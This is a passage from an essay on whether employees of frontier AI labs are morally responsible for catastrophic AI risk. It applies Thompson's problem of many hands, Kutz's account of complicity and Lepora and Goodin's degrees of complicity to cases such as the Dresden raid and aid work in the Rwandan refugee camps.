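# The problem of many hands and complicity: are employees of frontier AI labs individually responsible for catastrophic risk?

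## Thompson's problem of many hands: public officials and AI developers

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for an outcome to which many people in an organisation contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 in an essay about government officials, and philosophers of technology applied it to computing in the 1990s. It now applies to employees of frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these employees believe that their industry carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. No single employee decides the outcome, which leaves open whether each of them is individually responsible for the risk, or only some of them, or nobody.

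Thousands of people work at frontier AI labs, and each does only part of the work. Some collect and filter the text used to train a model. Others write the software that spreads training across many thousands of chips, adjust the trained model using human ratings, test it for dangerous abilities, or sell access to customers. An engineer who makes the training code a few per cent faster may never see a safety test, and the people who run those tests usually do not decide whether the company releases the model.

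Responsibility, blame, accountability and legal liability are different things, though ordinary speech often runs them together. A person is responsible for an outcome, in the sense used here, when it traces back to something they did or failed to do knowingly and freely. Blame also requires fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining it as causation plus fault. A driver who swerves into a parked car to avoid a child is responsible for the dent but not to blame for it. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) defines accountability as having to answer for an outcome or face sanctions, and holds that it should go together with responsibility. Often it does not, and a minister may have to resign over a blunder she never heard of. Legal liability is different again, because a court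 can order a company to pay for harm that was nobody's moral fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently confuse liability with responsibility.

### Two conditions for personal responsibility

When Thompson (1980) published *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, philosophers had begun to write about the morality of public office, but mostly about a single leader facing a terrible choice alone. In the essay, reprinted in Thompson (2004) as *The Problem of Many Hands*, he objects that this "lonely leader" is a poor model of government, where many officials contribute in many ways to every policy. Thompson thought the two usual ways of assigning responsibility in such a setting were both inadequate.

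One response to the problem of many hands is to blame whoever is at the top. This can be unfair, since that person may have been unable to prevent what happened. It also tends to have little effect. Thompson describes a ritual in which a political leader "takes responsibility", suffers few consequences, and thereby cuts short the search for the people who made the mistakes.

The other is to blame the collective, either by treating every member as equally guilty or by treating the organisation as the only guilty party. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that this leaves all the members equally blameworthy or all of them excused, whatever each one did. Individuals are also still affected, because they bear the penalties and have to carry out the reforms. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be a moral agent in its own right, but Thompson thinks the answer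 has little practical importance, because a government can fine a company either way. He has no objection to holding organisations responsible as long as individuals are held responsible too.

His alternative is personal responsibility, and it has two conditions. A person is morally responsible for an outcome insofar as

1. something the person did, or failed to do, was a cause of the outcome (causal responsibility), and
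2. the person did not act, or fail to act, in ignorance or under compulsion (volitional responsibility).

For the causal condition, Thompson starts from the familiar "but for" test, under which an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel 1988), a review of the book into which Thompson later worked the essay, notes that he describes this test as "deliberately weak". It is weak because a great many people can pass it at once. Passing it makes someone a cause, but whether they are an important cause depends on further judgments, often about what their position required of them. In Thompson's example, an oil company executive's failures contributed less to a spill than those of the workers on the rig, but the executive may still rank among its main causes if the executive's failures were a dereliction of duty.

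Under the volitional condition, responsibility comes in degrees, because people can be more or less ignorant and more or less constrained. Thompson adds that these degrees are not shares of a fixed total, as they would be if a court were dividing up a bill for compensation, so a second culprit does not halve the responsibility of the first. Employees who hope that a workforce of several thousand dilutes their own responsibility to nothing would need a reason to reject this claim, and the size of the workforce is not such a reason.

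### The excuses

Although the "but for" test is weak, it seems to excuse people who are replaceable, and organisations employ many of them. Such people can plead what Thompson calls the excuse from alternative cause: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." He observes that officials use this excuse more often than private individuals do because it is more often true in an organisation.

Thompson's reply comes out more clearly as a set of steps:

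1. Suppose that A is not responsible, because B would have done the same thing in A's place.
2. B, having done it, could have pointed to C in the same way, and C to someone else.
3. Whatever excuses A therefore excuses each of the others in turn.
4. So nobody is responsible.

Thompson treats step 4 as a reason to reject step 1. But step 4 is absurd only to someone who already believes that at least one individual must be responsible, and a defender of the collective view does not believe this. His reply does answer a person who shifts responsibility onto B by saying that it would have been B's doing, because the same reasoning excuses B. It does not answer a person who claims, without blaming B, that the outcome was fixed and their own act made no difference to it. Staff at AI labs often make this second claim about whole companies, arguing that a rival would build the technology anyway.

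Thompson needs a different causal test for overdetermined outcomes, those that would have happened even without any one person's contribution, and he takes one from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Suppose two people separately set fire to a house, and either fire would have destroyed it. On the "but for" test, neither person caused the destruction, because the house would have burned down anyway. On Hart and Honoré's test, an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it once we set aside every other act that would have been enough by itself. Each fire meets this condition, so both people are causes. The same is true of an official who signs an unlawful order that a willing deputy would otherwise have signed, because the official's signature is necessary once we set the deputy aside.

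This works for arsonists and deputies, but less well for a large staff. Suppose 3,000 people build a model and any 2,900 of them could have finished it. No one's work was enough by itself, so there is nothing to set aside, and no one's work was necessary, since the other 2,999 would have managed. Taken literally, the repaired test implies that none of the 3,000 is a cause. Legal theorists have a wider test for such cases, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary member of some group of acts that together were enough. Each engineer belongs to some group of 2,900 that could finish the model, but the remaining 2,899 could not finish it without that engineer, so all 3,000 are causes. Thompson's conclusion survives, but causation no longer distinguishes one employee from another, and only the volitional condition can. Christopher Kutz, writing in 2000, took a more drastic approach and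 grounded complicity in taking part, whether or not one's part makes a difference.

Thompson also finds causes by describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but particular individuals did cause the failure to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. This advice is sound and easy to apply to AI, since it will be simpler to say who skipped a safety test than who caused a catastrophe. But it also changes the subject somewhat, because it takes a further argument to show that the person responsible for skipping the test is also responsible for the deaths in the catastrophe.

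A variant of the excuse, that someone else would have done *worse*, is much harder to dismiss. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous student notes on the 1980 essay, Thompson's example is Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed at his post so that a more willing man would not take it. The argument about each person being excused in turn does not apply here, because if A really is more reluctant than B, then B cannot truthfully say that A would have done worse. But this claim is a justification rather than an excuse, since Gerstein does not deny having been a cause and claims that his presence did good on balance. Whether the justification succeeds depends on evidence about who the replacement would have been and what the person who stayed actually did with the position.

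Officials who plead "It's not my job" deny having been a cause at all. According to the Wikisum notes, Thompson accepts this plea when the office really is far removed from the chain of events. Advisers are harder to judge because someone else makes the decision, which seems to break the connection between their advice and the result. In a later essay, Thompson rejected three arguments advisers use to clear themselves: that they did not cause the decision, that they did not intend its results, and that their role was only to advise. He argued that each treats one feature of advising as the whole test of responsibility, though each may contribute something to a fuller account. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his collected essays, *Restoring Responsibility*, Thompson also assigns even low-level bureaucrats some responsibility for institutional failings, and measures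 it by what an average bureaucrat could have accomplished in the circumstances.

Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An official who arranges not to know something in order to deny it later is not excused, and neither is one who ought to have found out. For Thompson, an executive who did not foresee that a particular drilling team would neglect a particular procedure is still not excused if mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when a company rewards its crews for finishing fast. He also lets the standard of negligence depend partly on how much is at stake for society, which would make it very strict for anyone working on a technology that might kill a great many people. An employee who already believes in the danger cannot plead ignorance of it, though they may have other excuses.

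The last excuse is "I had no choice." Officials who say this were rarely literally forced to act. They mean that they did not choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Thompson responds by looking at which options they really had. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they had the authority to make the companies spend more on safety.

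Officials' options can be limited by decisions they made in earlier jobs, and they remain responsible for those decisions. Dobel retells Thompson's example of Abe Beame, mayor of New York during the city's fiscal crisis of the 1970s. Beame was not really to blame for the measures that the crisis forced on him as mayor. But as the city's controller, and before that as budget director and assistant budget director, he had played a large part in the accounting practices that brought the crisis on.

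Dobel also lists the ordinary judgments that the theory supports. People who fight a policy are less responsible for it than people who push it, and those with more knowledge, access or resources are more responsible than those with less. People who know of a wrong but lack the power to stop it are still obliged to try to persuade others. Dobel gives A. Ernest Fitzgerald as an example of someone with good reason to persist. Fitzgerald, an Air Force budget analyst, exposed the cost overruns on the C-5A transport plane and kept working against them after his superiors harassed and transferred him.

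### Harm beyond the sum of the faults

Thompson thinks investigators can pursue individuals much further than they usually do, but he concedes in his 2017 essay that this approach has a limit. Even if investigators named everyone who made a mistake in an oil spill or a financial crisis and gave each the blame they deserved, the harm would still be larger than all of those faults combined. This is a serious concession in the case of AI, where the harm could be as large as a harm can be and the individual faults might be quite ordinary, such as a rushed test or a worry that nobody passed on.

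Thompson proposes shifting attention from outcomes to the design of organisations. If a structure predictably produces disasters, people who knew this and had the power to change it are responsible for failing to do so. But blame for past design is also hard to assign, because a structure is usually the work of many people over many years, and those who saw its defects often could not fix them. Thompson therefore makes the duty forward-looking. The organisation or the state appoints particular overseers to monitor the structure and to change it or recommend changes. Although he admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many, it is clear whom to blame if the overseers neglect their duty and disaster follows.

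Overseers must be independent and knowledgeable. These requirements match the two parts of the volitional condition, because an independent overseer does not act under pressure and a knowledgeable one does not act in ignorance. The requirements are in tension, since the best knowledge of an organisation comes from years inside it and from friends who still work there, and those ties threaten independence.

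Overseers also need to know what individuals did. Thompson's cautionary example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which decided not to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks that this decision weakened both the history and the proposals for reform. The final report says that "information was not shared", but a reader who wants to redesign the relevant office cannot learn whose office it was. The counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke complained that the Bush administration had downgraded his post and that Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had not taken the threat seriously. Without the names, readers cannot tell whether that was a personal failing or a structural defect that would have hampered anyone. Thompson thinks that the commission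 on the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, which killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil, did better. It assigned no specific blame either, but it traced the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes.

Appointing overseers is useful partly because people then know whom to blame afterwards, but after an extinction nobody would be left to blame them. The remedy can then help only through the incentive it gives overseers beforehand, which depends on their being able to change something in time. It also settles little for an engineer who is not an overseer, beyond giving them someone to take a worry to.

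### From officials to developers

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay. Computers were taking over consequential tasks, and she feared that no one would take responsibility when they caused harm. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that injured and killed patients. Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability. One is the problem of many hands. The others are that developers dismiss bugs as an unavoidable part of software, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

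In 2022, Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, re-examined the four barriers for machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that someone wrote. They connect each barrier to a part of the definition of blame. Many hands make it hard to see who caused the harm, and talk of bugs makes it hard to see that anyone was at fault. Blaming the computer hides the people who could answer, and ownership without liability separates accountability from blame altogether. They also use the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum that can demand explanations and impose penalties. Accountability in practice then requires specifying who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Thompson's theory mostly concerns who answers and for what.

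Machine learning increases the number of people who shape a system. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023), in its summary of this work, lists product designers, engineers, managers, researchers and data scientists, who all contribute at different stages. Machine learning also makes it more tempting to use the computer as a scapegoat. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which develops the same analysis, cites Nissenbaum's comparison of blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. It adds that even the well-meant phrase "accountable algorithms" places responsibility on the technology that belongs with the developers, owners and operators.

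In *Excuses, excuses* (2025), Tricia Griffin, Brian Green and Jos Welie compare Thompson's and Nissenbaum's accounts of excuses with studies of how AI developers see their own moral position. They conclude that developers are central to the business but marginal as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable. They also find that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role, but lack a community to which they could submit their choices for ethical scrutiny.

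The most useful evidence comes from Griffin's interviews with 40 developers between February and October 2022. She found them through LinkedIn and referrals, across several industries and countries, promised them anonymity, and did not ask about particular employers or projects. Seventeen said that they could pause a project, or pull a component out of use, while someone investigated a possible harm. Thirteen could only raise the matter with a manager, and seven lacked the authority to pause anything. (Griffin did not ask the other three.) So "I had no choice" would have been false for many of them. Sixteen thought that developers in their position ought to have the power to pause work, and eighteen thought that they ought only to be able to raise the alarm.

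Other answers come close to Thompson's excuses. Many interviewees called their systems "just tools" and left the ethics to the users, which is a version of "not my job". Seventeen considered the occupation neither ethical nor unethical. Yet the same people described choices about how much safety to trade for fairness, or which data to discard, as technical settings, often without noticing that they had made a moral decision. Thompson's standard probably would not excuse this kind of ignorance, since nothing hid the facts from them. Ignorance is a stronger excuse where a system was so large that few developers could see the whole of it. *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, 2024) lists the narrow scope of technical work among the barriers to better judgment, along with incentives that favour profit and prestige.

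This was not a sample of frontier lab staff. The interviews ended before the release of ChatGPT, volunteers for a study of ethics may care about it more than their colleagues do, and the harms discussed were mostly unfairness and opacity. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, an interview about the doctoral thesis, Griffin dismisses the idea of an imminent robot apocalypse. Griffin gives the Dutch child benefit scandal as an example of harm, in which an algorithm marked single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as likely fraudsters. The range of things a developer can do does carry over to the labs. In Griffin's account, these include quitting, blowing the whistle, and quiet sabotage, in which the developer does the job badly or claims that an unethical request is technically impossible.

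Some philosophers think that AI raises a problem beyond many hands, which they call a responsibility gap: a learning system does harm that nobody controlled or could have foreseen, so nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that this gap reduces to the problem of many hands and the older question of collective agency. Maximilian Kiener goes further and denies that there is a gap. Kiener argues that AI harms produce an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible for the same harm and the difficulty is deciding what to do about so many of them. This is consistent with Thompson's refusal to treat responsibility as a fixed sum. If Kiener and Thompson are both right, lab employees are not less responsible because they have many colleagues, and the remaining question is how much anyone can reasonably demand of each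 of them.

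## Kutz on taking part: bomber crews and weapons engineers

Over three days in February 1945, Allied bombers attacked Dresden and started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of civilians. The philosopher Christopher Kutz uses the raid as a leading example in his book *Complicity* (2000). He writes that about 8,000 crewmen flew more than 1,000 sorties, and that each man's contribution was "marginal to the point of insignificance" (quoted in Stewart, *Overdetermined Atrocities*, 2012). If one plane had stayed on the ground, just as many people would have died. Kutz assumes that the raid was inhumane and had no strategic value, so the crews cannot defend themselves by saying that it was justified.

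They have another defence. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, sets out two common-sense assumptions that would clear every man on the raid:

1. The Individual Difference Principle: people are accountable for a harm only if something they did made a difference to whether it occurred.
2. The Control Principle: people are accountable for a harm only if they could control whether it occurred, by producing it or preventing it.

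No crewman made a difference to whether the firestorm happened, and none could have prevented it. The same is true of the many thousands who planned the raid or supported it from the ground. Kutz (2000), in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, argues that because institutions consist only of individuals, if no individual is accountable, nobody is accountable for what they all did together. Thompson responded to this problem by keeping causation as a condition of responsibility and revising the test for it. Kutz drops the condition for things people do together but keeps it for things they do alone.

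### The Complicity Principle

Kutz's replacement, the Complicity Principle, has two clauses:

- Basis: people are accountable for what others do if they intentionally take part in the wrong that those others do, or in the harm that they cause.
- Object: they are accountable for the whole of what the group does together, however little difference they made to it.

A great deal depends on what it is to take part intentionally. Kutz's answer is the participatory intention, which Lawson (2011) discusses in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*. It is an intention to do one's part in a collective act, where one's part is the task one ought to perform if the group is to reach its shared goal. Kutz illustrates it with a picnic:

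1. One friend sets out to buy cheese and another sets out to buy wine. Each intends something that she can do alone.
2. Each runs her errand for the sake of the picnic.
3. Their ideas of the picnic overlap, which means that at least one possible afternoon would satisfy both of them. They need not agree on the details.
4. They are therefore acting together. The first friend can say "I bought the cheese", and Kutz calls her the exclusive author of that purchase. Both can say "We had a picnic", and each is an inclusive author of the picnic.
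5. The cheese buyer's link to the picnic is her purpose, so it would hold even if nobody ate the cheese.

Other philosophers of action set stricter conditions. Michael Bratman, for instance, thinks that two people share an intention only if each knows of the other's intention and has her own partly because of it. Kutz deliberately sets a weaker condition, so that members of a crime syndicate don't escape responsibility because their bosses told each of them only about his own task. His condition also suits a large company, where most of the staff have never met.

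A navigator over Dresden steers his plane as his part in burning the city, so he is an inclusive author of the fire. Kutz holds that he is accountable for it because the raid expresses his own conception of what he is doing, so his will shows in what the other crews do as members of the raid. He would not be accountable for a theft that another airman committed on leave. The step from authorship to accountability is the least secure in the theory. The navigator can truthfully say "we burned Dresden", but what anyone may demand of him as a result needs further argument.

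### Accountability for the whole

Kutz holds each crewman accountable for the whole firestorm, and agrees with Thompson that adding men does not reduce each man's responsibility. Dividing the deaths by the number of crewmen would be simpler. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the raids killed 24,000 people. Each of the 8,000 men would then answer for three deaths. But no navigator killed three particular people, and if the Allies had used twice as many men to do the same damage, each man's share would have fallen to one and a half deaths although he did the same thing.

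Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher of collective action, objects that this is very hard to believe if it means that we may blame any one bomber for the destruction of a city. If it means only that onlookers may reproach him, she says, it is true but tells us little.

Kutz answers that accountability has a threshold, and that passing it does not settle what should follow. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000) he argues that the right response depends on the positions of the agent, the victims and the onlookers, and on their relationships to one another. Levine, who knows Kutz well, thinks nobody should accuse the crewmen of homicide. But they have a lasting connection to the firestorm that a man who spent the war at home in Iowa lacks. They owe regret, memory and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany. Levine would consider a crewman morally defective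 if he said he did not care what had happened because he had not affected the numbers. This seems a fair reply to Gilbert, although it leaves open how to rank participants by degree of blame, which Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin later took up.

Kutz does offer a rough ranking of responsibility. In one of his examples, a company makes land mines and sells them to poor countries. Its vice-president for sales has to promote the mines, perhaps by stressing how destructive or reliable they are, so she cannot do her job without identifying with their use. A mid-level engineer can do his job without thinking much about their use, and a shipping clerk's role is more peripheral still. Lawson adds that the ranking depends on the kind of job and very little on the amount of work. A vice-president who comes in only now and then to make a decision is still more responsible than a clerk who works twelve-hour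 shifts. Causal contribution matters only when comparing people with similar roles.

### "I only work in the lab"

Of these three, the engineer is the most useful for thinking about AI companies. He designs control modules and has reason to believe they go into land mines as well as ordinary consumer products. He may be sceptical of what the company is doing. He takes part intentionally if we describe him as "doing his part in producing whatever the company sells", but not if we describe him as "doing his part in selling land mines for wars in poor countries", because he need not intend those sales, let alone the civilian casualties. Kutz thinks the engineer's continuing work with the company is enough to make him a participant, though a less accountable one than the vice-president.

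Miriam, a pacifist who does research in a university laboratory, has a more careful defence. The Defense Department pays for her lab's work on a technology that the military will probably use in weapons. She admits to taking part in something, but says it is only the work of the lab. Kutz replies that her daily work can't be understood apart from the larger project, because somebody chose the research problems and pays for the equipment in order to get the technology. He also thinks the best explanation of her saying "I only work in the lab" is that she already accepts that she is implicated.

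That last argument is weak. Miriam might say it simply because a friend has accused her of building weapons, and innocent people deny accusations too. The argument from intelligibility is better, but Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, objects that Kutz makes it depend on psychology. Kutz says that Miriam cannot plausibly sustain her view of her role, given what she does. But someone good enough at self-deception could keep the lab and the weapons apart in her mind for a whole career, and it would be odd if this cleared her.

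Kutz partly agrees. He wants an argument that holds however well Miriam deceives herself, and that she ought to accept as much as an observer would. Pauer-Studer doubts that he can get one from psychology. She instead asks whether a person's description of her job is coherent given the rules and aims of the institution that makes it a job. A basketball player can commit fouls, but he cannot reject the rules that define the game and still be a basketball player. Similarly, a frontier lab employee who says "I only test the models for dangerous abilities" would have to explain how her post could exist in a company that was not building the models. Pauer-Studer's test is stricter on this employee than Kutz's because it does not depend on the employee's state of mind. But it establishes only that she belongs to the enterprise, which might be a good one.

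### An engineer who trains frontier models

Imagine an engineer who writes the software that keeps a training run going when chips fail. She believes there is a one in twenty chance that models of this kind will eventually cause a catastrophe. She writes the software so that her company can train and sell a model, which is a participatory intention. Given what Kutz says about Miriam, the engineer can't reply that she only fixes crashes, so she is an inclusive author of the model. It is less clear that she is an inclusive author of a catastrophe, because nobody at the company is trying to cause one. The Dresden crews, by contrast, set out to burn a city, and land mines injure people when they work as designed.

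Kutz's statements support a broad reading. In *Problematic Accountability*, a later chapter of his book, he writes that people who take part in governments and companies are accountable for the collective harms that arise from them. He makes an exception for environmental damage. Drivers who pollute the air are not carrying out a collective act, so the usual basis for the principle is missing. An AI company's employees, unlike the drivers, act together under managers and towards a common product.

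The exception may apply to the industry as a whole. If several companies caused a catastrophe by hurrying one another into carelessness, no group would have performed the act of racing, just as no group performs the act of polluting. Under Kutz's principle, the engineer would be accountable for her own company's haste but not obviously for its rivals' haste, even though the combination did the damage.

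Kutz opens the book with a list of ways in which people find themselves connected to harm. One of them, helping to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerously defective fuel system, is close to the engineer's case. Another is administering a national health service that carelessly allows the distribution of blood contaminated with HIV. Nobody at the car company wants to hurt customers, and the people running the health service may not even know of the danger. Kutz therefore clearly means complicity to extend to harm that nobody intended, although he doesn't yet give an argument about any of these examples.

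The car example also suggests how the principle could extend that far. The company wrongs its customers by intentionally selling them a car it knows to be dangerous, so the principal wrongdoing (the wrong to which an accomplice contributes) occurs before the first fire. Similarly, if an AI company wrongs people by exposing them to a risk of extinction without their agreement, its engineers are already taking part in that wrong, and the catastrophe would be the harm that resulted from it. If the company is justified in running the risk, because the risk is tiny or because stopping would be worse, there is no wrong for them to be complicit in. Whether this engineer intends a catastrophe therefore matters less than whether her company is justified in running the risk, and the Complicity Principle does not settle that question.

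A carmaker that sells a million cars with a bad fuel system can be nearly certain that some will catch fire, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe is disputed. The fires have also usually happened by the time anyone assigns blame. The philosopher Tracy Isaacs, criticising Kutz, points out that nobody can be responsible for taking part in a collective action that never takes place. By the same reasoning, no lab employee is yet accountable for a catastrophe, though employees may be accountable for the risk.

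Lawson would change the principle so that it covers unintended harm directly. On his version, people are accountable when they *knowingly* contribute to a harmful outcome of what many people do, whether or not they share a goal. He has drivers and climate change in mind, but his version would also apply across rival AI companies. It makes a great many people complicit, including the driver on her way to do charity work. Lawson accepts this, but adds that such remote contributors are blameworthy only in a minimal sense, and that ordinary circumstances can justify what they do. For example, a shipping clerk with a family to support and few other job options is almost certainly justified.

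Even this version does not quite fit the engineer. Lawson requires people to know that they are contributing to a harm, and leaves aside those who merely ought to know. The engineer knows only that she is contributing to a one-in-twenty chance of harm. A principle for her case would have to be about recklessness, which means knowingly running a serious risk.

In a later article, *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) discusses recklessness, though only in connection with criminal liability. He considers the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending harsh interrogation after 2001. Some of the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq was an unintended effect of policies the lawyers had facilitated. American law generally requires an accomplice to intend the crime, and Kutz thinks there are strong arguments against lowering that standard to recklessness. But if it should ever be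 lower, he writes, it should be lower here, because the risks were extremely grave and officials were well aware of them. Someone who builds frontier models while believing that they might kill everyone meets both conditions. It is presumably easier to justify moral blame for recklessness than criminal liability, since blame does not carry a prison sentence.

### Whether an accomplice must be a cause

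The legal philosopher John Gardner rejects Kutz's attempt to do without causation. In *Complicity and causality* (2006), he argues that accomplices always make a difference, but that they differ from other wrongdoers by making it through someone else's action. A man who hires a killer, for example, helps to cause a death without doing the killing himself.

The obvious difficulty is that a wrongdoer may not have needed the help. Suppose a man lends a burglar tools, and the burglar would have got in without them. Gardner answers that the lender has still brought about a burglary committed with his help. He has also prevented one that would have happened without it, but he may not simply subtract the second from the first. Gardner says the same about an arms dealer who pleads that somebody else would sell the weapons if he did not, which is Thompson's excuse from alternative cause. The dealer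 can use his competitors' sales to justify his own only if he sells *in order to* prevent theirs, and he obviously does not. An AI researcher can offer that justification if she took her job to keep out someone more reckless, but not if she took it for the salary and thought of the reckless replacement only when a friend criticised her.

Kutz replies that Gardner has made causation too easy to find. Someone who says hello to a burglar on his way to the house also changes the burglary, into one preceded by a greeting, but nobody thinks the greeter is an accomplice. Kutz takes his own example from a New Zealand court case, in which a man named Larkin overheard people at a party planning to rob a liquor store and went to stand watch outside it without telling them. When the police came, someone else shouted first. The court found that Larkin had arrived after the burglary was over and convicted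 him only as an accessory after the fact, but Kutz asks us to suppose that he had been on time. Larkin's presence would then have changed nothing about the burglary, yet Kutz thinks he would plainly have been an accomplice.

He concludes that possible causation is enough. The act must be of a kind that could have helped, such as keeping a lookout but not offering a greeting, even if it made no difference on the occasion. Gardner's paper already contains an answer, which is that an attempt to help that has no effect may be wrong, but it is a failed attempt and not complicity. Both would hold Larkin responsible for something, but they disagree about whether he is responsible for the burglary or only for trying to help with it.

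We can also keep causation as a condition and still hold the Dresden crews accountable if we describe the fire in finer detail. Without a given plane's bombs, it would have spread slightly differently or a little later, so the crew made a difference to how and when the city burned. Kutz considers this move a stipulation that sheds no light on the ethics. But he needs some account of harms that have too many causes and no common plan behind them. When fishing fleets off Newfoundland destroyed the cod stock, probably no single trawler mattered, and the crews had no joint project. If the first fact rules out causal responsibility and the second rules out complicity, nobody was to blame. It is hard even to say whose conduct to examine without asking who caught the fish.

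The dispute makes no practical difference for most technical staff at a frontier lab, because they both take part in building the models and contribute causally to the result. It would matter for an engineer who spent two years on a model that the company then scrapped, if another of the company's models, which did not draw on her work at all, later caused a catastrophe. She would not be an accomplice to the catastrophe on Gardner's view, but she may well be one on Kutz's, provided that she worked on the scrapped model as her part in the same project.

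## Lepora and Goodin on degrees of complicity: aid workers in Rwandan refugee camps

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda murdered at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A Tutsi-led rebel army then drove the extremists out, and they fled to Tanzania and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) along with many more Hutu civilians. Relief agencies fed the refugees in the camps there, including the people who had carried out the genocide.

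Bradol and Le Pape (2017), in *Humanitarian aid, genocide and mass killings*, use the archives of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) to show how the killers profited from aid. At Benaco camp in Tanzania, the UN refugee agency worked from a count of 340,000 people, which it had drawn up with Rwandan mayors who took part in the genocide. MSF's own surveys suggested 220,000 at most. At half a kilo of food per person per day, the difference of 120,000 people meant sixty extra tonnes a day. The leaders sold food to Tanzanian traders, and the diverted aid helped to pay for their militias. But the agencies were also saving lives. Around Goma in Zaire, almost 50,000 refugees died within a month of arriving, mainly from cholera and dysentery, and MSF was running the treatment centres.

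MSF's national sections largely agreed about these facts but disagreed about what to do. On 28 October 1994 the French section's board voted to leave all the camps in both countries, arguing that staying would make the section an accomplice of the killers. The section also had a medical reason for leaving Tanzania. Its coordinator there said that 2 to 4 per cent of the refugees were malnourished, compared with about 7 per cent of local Tanzanians, according to The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps*. Some of the section's field staff were unconvinced, because three-quarters of the people in their camp were women and children under fifteen.

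MSF's Belgian and Dutch sections stayed. The Belgian coordinator in Goma admitted that aid was feeding a "monster", but he thought MSF still had some influence over the camps and should leave only if it lost that influence. The Dutch had listed in advance what would justify leaving, including a finding that their support for a militarised system did more harm than good. MSF also asked for an international force to police the camps, but only one country was willing to take part. In August 1995 both sections decided to end most of their work in the camps. The medical emergency had largely passed, and the Dutch added that the killers were still in control after months of fruitless public protest.

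Chiara Lepora, a doctor with MSF, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, examine the camps in detail in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They take the principal wrongdoing to be the militias' use of civilians as human shields. They argue that the agencies were complicit in this because they knowingly supplied things the militias needed, but do not accuse them of complicity in the genocide itself. In their view, the agencies did not collaborate, since none of them adopted the militias' plan, and "connivance" is too weak a word because the agencies did more than look away.

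Lepora and Goodin nevertheless think that medical and logistical help was acceptable at the height of the cholera epidemic. In other circumstances, they write, agencies should refuse to help if the harm they do through the wrongdoers outweighs the good they do directly. They consider the original decision to let militias and civilians settle together an essential contribution to the wrong, because without it the militias could not have hidden behind the refugees. All three MSF sections were complicit while they worked in the camps. Whether they should have stayed during the months that divided them, from autumn 1994 to summer 1995, is a matter of judgement that depends on how much good they could still expect to do.

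### Contributing without joining in

Kutz holds each bomber crewman accountable for the whole raid and offers only a rough ranking of blame. Lepora and Goodin want a finer one. In their 2017 summary of the book, they define complicity as a secondary contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that someone else commits. A getaway driver who belongs to a gang of bank robbers is more than complicit, because his driving is part of the robbery. A taxi driver is complicit if the robbers hire him afterwards and he takes a share of the money knowing where it came from. Someone who forgives the robbers years later contributes nothing, unless the prospect of forgiveness encouraged them.

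Lepora and Goodin suggest that the bomber crews over Dresden, like the getaway driver, jointly committed the wrong, since their actions together constituted the firebombing. Whether the same is true of an engineer who trains frontier models depends on what the wrong is. She is one of the people committing it if the wrong is training a dangerous model, but she contributes from outside if it is the executives' decision to expose the public to the risk. The rest of Lepora and Goodin's theory applies to her only in the second case.

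Lepora and Goodin set a low minimum threshold for complicity. A person must voluntarily do something that contributes to another's wrong, and she must know, or be someone who could and should have known, both that she is contributing and that the other's act is wrong. The word "could" matters because nobody is at fault for not knowing what she had no way of finding out.

Kutz also requires a participatory intention. Lepora and Goodin reply that he confuses participating with contributing. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. A contributor need not share the wrongdoer's purpose either. Crossing the threshold means only that a person has to justify her contribution, and she may be able to do so fully.

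Lepora and Goodin also judge an act by what the person could reasonably have expected beforehand, whether or not the wrong ever occurs. We can therefore assess a lab employee before any catastrophe. But, as in Kutz's theory, she can be complicit only if her company is doing something wrong. If she sincerely believes the company is justified in running the risk, she is complicit only if she is mistaken and should have known better.

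### The formula

Above the threshold, Lepora and Goodin grade what they call pro tanto blame, which is the blame that an act attracts in one respect, before we ask whether other reasons justify it. They make it a function of four factors:

- Badness is how bad the principal wrongdoing is, which is different from how blameworthy the wrongdoer is. In one of their examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but he acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame.
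- Responsibility depends on how voluntary the contribution was, and on what the contributor knew or should have known about its effect and about the wrongness of what it helped.
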